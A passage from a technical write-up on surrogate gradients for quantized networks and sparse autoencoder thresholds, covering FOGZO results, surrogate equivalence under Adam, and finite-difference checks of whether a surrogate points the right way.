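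In the cubic example at θ = 0.3, the identity surrogate is −0.25, so gradient descent wrongly raises θ. With ε = 0.29 and no added noise, the method compares the loss at θ = 0.59, which is 0.75, with the loss at θ = 0.01, which is 0. The corrected gradient is about 1.3, so θ falls as it should. At θ = 0.1, both test points round to 0 and the corrected gradient is zero, which stops θ from rising but doesn't lower it.

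FOGZO needs two extra forward passes per training step. In networks with 2-bit weights and one fixed quantization step size for all layers, it raised the accuracy of DeiT-Tiny, a small image transformer, from 62.72% to 70.06%, and that of ResNet-18 from 79.92% to 80.42%. Most gains were smaller when each layer learned its own step size with LSQ. FOGZO then raised DeiT-Tiny's accuracy from 72.76% to 72.92%, well within the variation between runs, and ResNet-50's from 82.81% to 83.67%. DeiT-Tiny's large gain with the fixed step size may therefore have come partly from compensating for a poor step size.

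The extra passes can still be worth the time they take. Yang and Aamodt trained a small language model for 3.7 hours in two ways. Plain straight-through training covered more text and reached a perplexity of 38.25, while using FOGZO for the last 30% of the steps gave 37.93. When they trained for 3.3 hours and used FOGZO for the last 10%, the difference was only 0.02.

These experiments used rounded weights and activations, but the method should transfer to an SAE's thresholds. Two more passes through the SAE take little compute compared with generating the language model's activations. But a single measurement tests all the thresholds together, so it could correct the overall step while individual thresholds still move the wrong way.

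### Does Adam make surrogates equivalent?

Schoenbauer and colleagues prove that most surrogates train a network with rounded weights in nearly the same way, which suggests that their individual biases matter little there. Under plain gradient descent, a network trained with a custom surrogate behaves almost exactly like one trained with the identity, after a change to the starting weights and the learning rate. Under Adam, this holds without those changes.

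The surrogate multiplies each weight's gradient by a positive factor that depends only on where the weight lies between two switching points. Because the weight moves slowly, this factor is nearly constant over the steps that Adam averages, so Adam's rescaling cancels it.

Schoenbauer and colleagues compared the identity with a surrogate built from tanh curves, using 2-bit weights. In a ResNet-50 trained with Adam, the two surrogates gave validation accuracies of 70.01% and 69.37%, and 72.2% of the final rounded weights agreed. Changing the learning rate by 1% gave 76.3% agreement, so switching surrogates altered the final weights only slightly more than this trivial change did. The two ResNet-50 runs shared the first 10 of their 100 epochs, which made agreement more likely.

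The proof requires a small learning rate and a surrogate that varies smoothly and stays above some positive minimum. A surrogate that is zero outside a range is equivalent to a clipped identity with a matching range, rather than the plain identity. Most importantly, the result covers rounded weights, not activations.

The gates in an SAE don't meet that last condition. A weight has one position for the whole batch, so the surrogate multiplies every sample's contribution by the same factor, but for a threshold the factor depends on each sample's distance z − θ, so the choice of surrogate changes how much each sample counts. In the batch of four samples used earlier, a window of width 0.2 raised the threshold and ProLU-STE lowered it, and Adam's rescaling cannot make the signs of those updates agree.

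### How to check a surrogate

The most direct check compares the surrogate with a finite difference. Hold everything else fixed, choose one latent and compute the average loss, including the sparsity penalty, on a large batch with the threshold at θ + δ and at θ − δ. Then calculate

(L(θ + δ) − L(θ − δ)) / 2δ

and compare it with the surrogate's average on the same batch. Both losses should use the same samples. In the evenly spread example with λ = 0.3 and θ = 0.5, a million samples and δ = 0.01 give the true slope of −0.05 with a standard error of about 0.0004. With a separate million samples for each threshold, the standard error would be about 0.009, because differences between unrelated samples would no longer cancel.

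Only samples with pre-activations between θ − δ and θ + δ change the result, so a practitioner can recompute the loss for those alone. The example has about 20,000 of them. A rare latent may have only a handful, in which case it needs a larger batch or a larger δ. Halving δ and repeating the calculation shows whether the estimate depends on the choice of δ.

Repeating this for a few hundred latents gives the share for which the surrogate has the right sign. A share near one half means the surrogate is no better than guessing. The count should exclude latents whose true slope is close to zero, because noise determines the sign measured for them. Sorting the latents by how often they fire can show whether the surrogate works for common latents but fails for rare ones.

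Because latents overlap, threshold changes that each lower the loss alone may raise it when made together. One test is to move all the thresholds in the surrogate's descent direction by increasing amounts and plot the loss. The loss should fall at first. If it rises even for very small moves, the surrogate gradient has a negative inner product with the true gradient.

Rest points, where training settles, need a separate test. One option is to freeze the encoder and decoder after training, try a range of values for one threshold, and check whether the trained value is close to the best one. Another, borrowed from Yin and colleagues' work on ResNet-20, is to start from the best available solution and continue training with the surrogate at a tiny learning rate. If the loss rises steadily, the surrogate is pushing training away from that solution.

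For rounded weights and pruning masks, a histogram of the stored values can reveal oscillation. Nagel and colleagues found a large fraction of MobileNetV2's stored weights right at a switching point after training had apparently converged. Counting how often each weight changes level in the last thousand steps identifies the ones to freeze. For a windowed surrogate, the corresponding measure is how many samples per batch fall inside each latent's window.

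All of these checks use the training loss. If that loss differs from what researchers want, as Taggart suspected for ProLU, a surrogate could fail these checks and still produce a better SAE. L0 and the damage to the language model's predictions are therefore worth recording alongside the loss.
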